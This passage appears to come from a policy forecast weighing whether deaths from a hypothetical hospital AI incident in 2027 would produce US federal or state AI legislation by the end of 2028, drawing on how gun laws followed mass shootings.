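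Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either the signature of Trump, who opposes strict regulation, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Congress passed a narrow gun law within a month of Uvalde, and it could pass a narrow law on hospital AI in a similar way. A broad law would most likely come from a bargain in which the industry accepts national safety standards and Congress overrides state laws in return. Leading the Future already wants a single national set of rules. The resulting law would tighten the rules in most states and loosen them in California, New York and Illinois, so it would be as hard to classify as stricter or looser as Florida's law after Parkland.

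The forecast also assumes that few legislators change their minds, because legislators hardly changed how they voted on guns after a shooting in their own district. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because members of Congress are not yet as polarised over AI as they are over guns. The votes against the ban on state AI laws and for the Take It Down Act were nearly unanimous, and many legislators have hardly any voting record on AI to be consistent with. If a substantial number who had opposed AI rules before October 2027 voted for them in 2028, the incident would have changed minds, as people who believe in warning shots expect, and the chances in the table would be too low.

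The end of 2028 is an arbitrary cutoff for the forecast, because a new law may have to wait for an election, as Virginia's gun laws did. A state that did nothing in its 2028 session might act in 2029 under a new majority that the deaths may have helped elect. The forecast is worth checking again then, although other incidents will probably have made it harder to tell which one led to the law.
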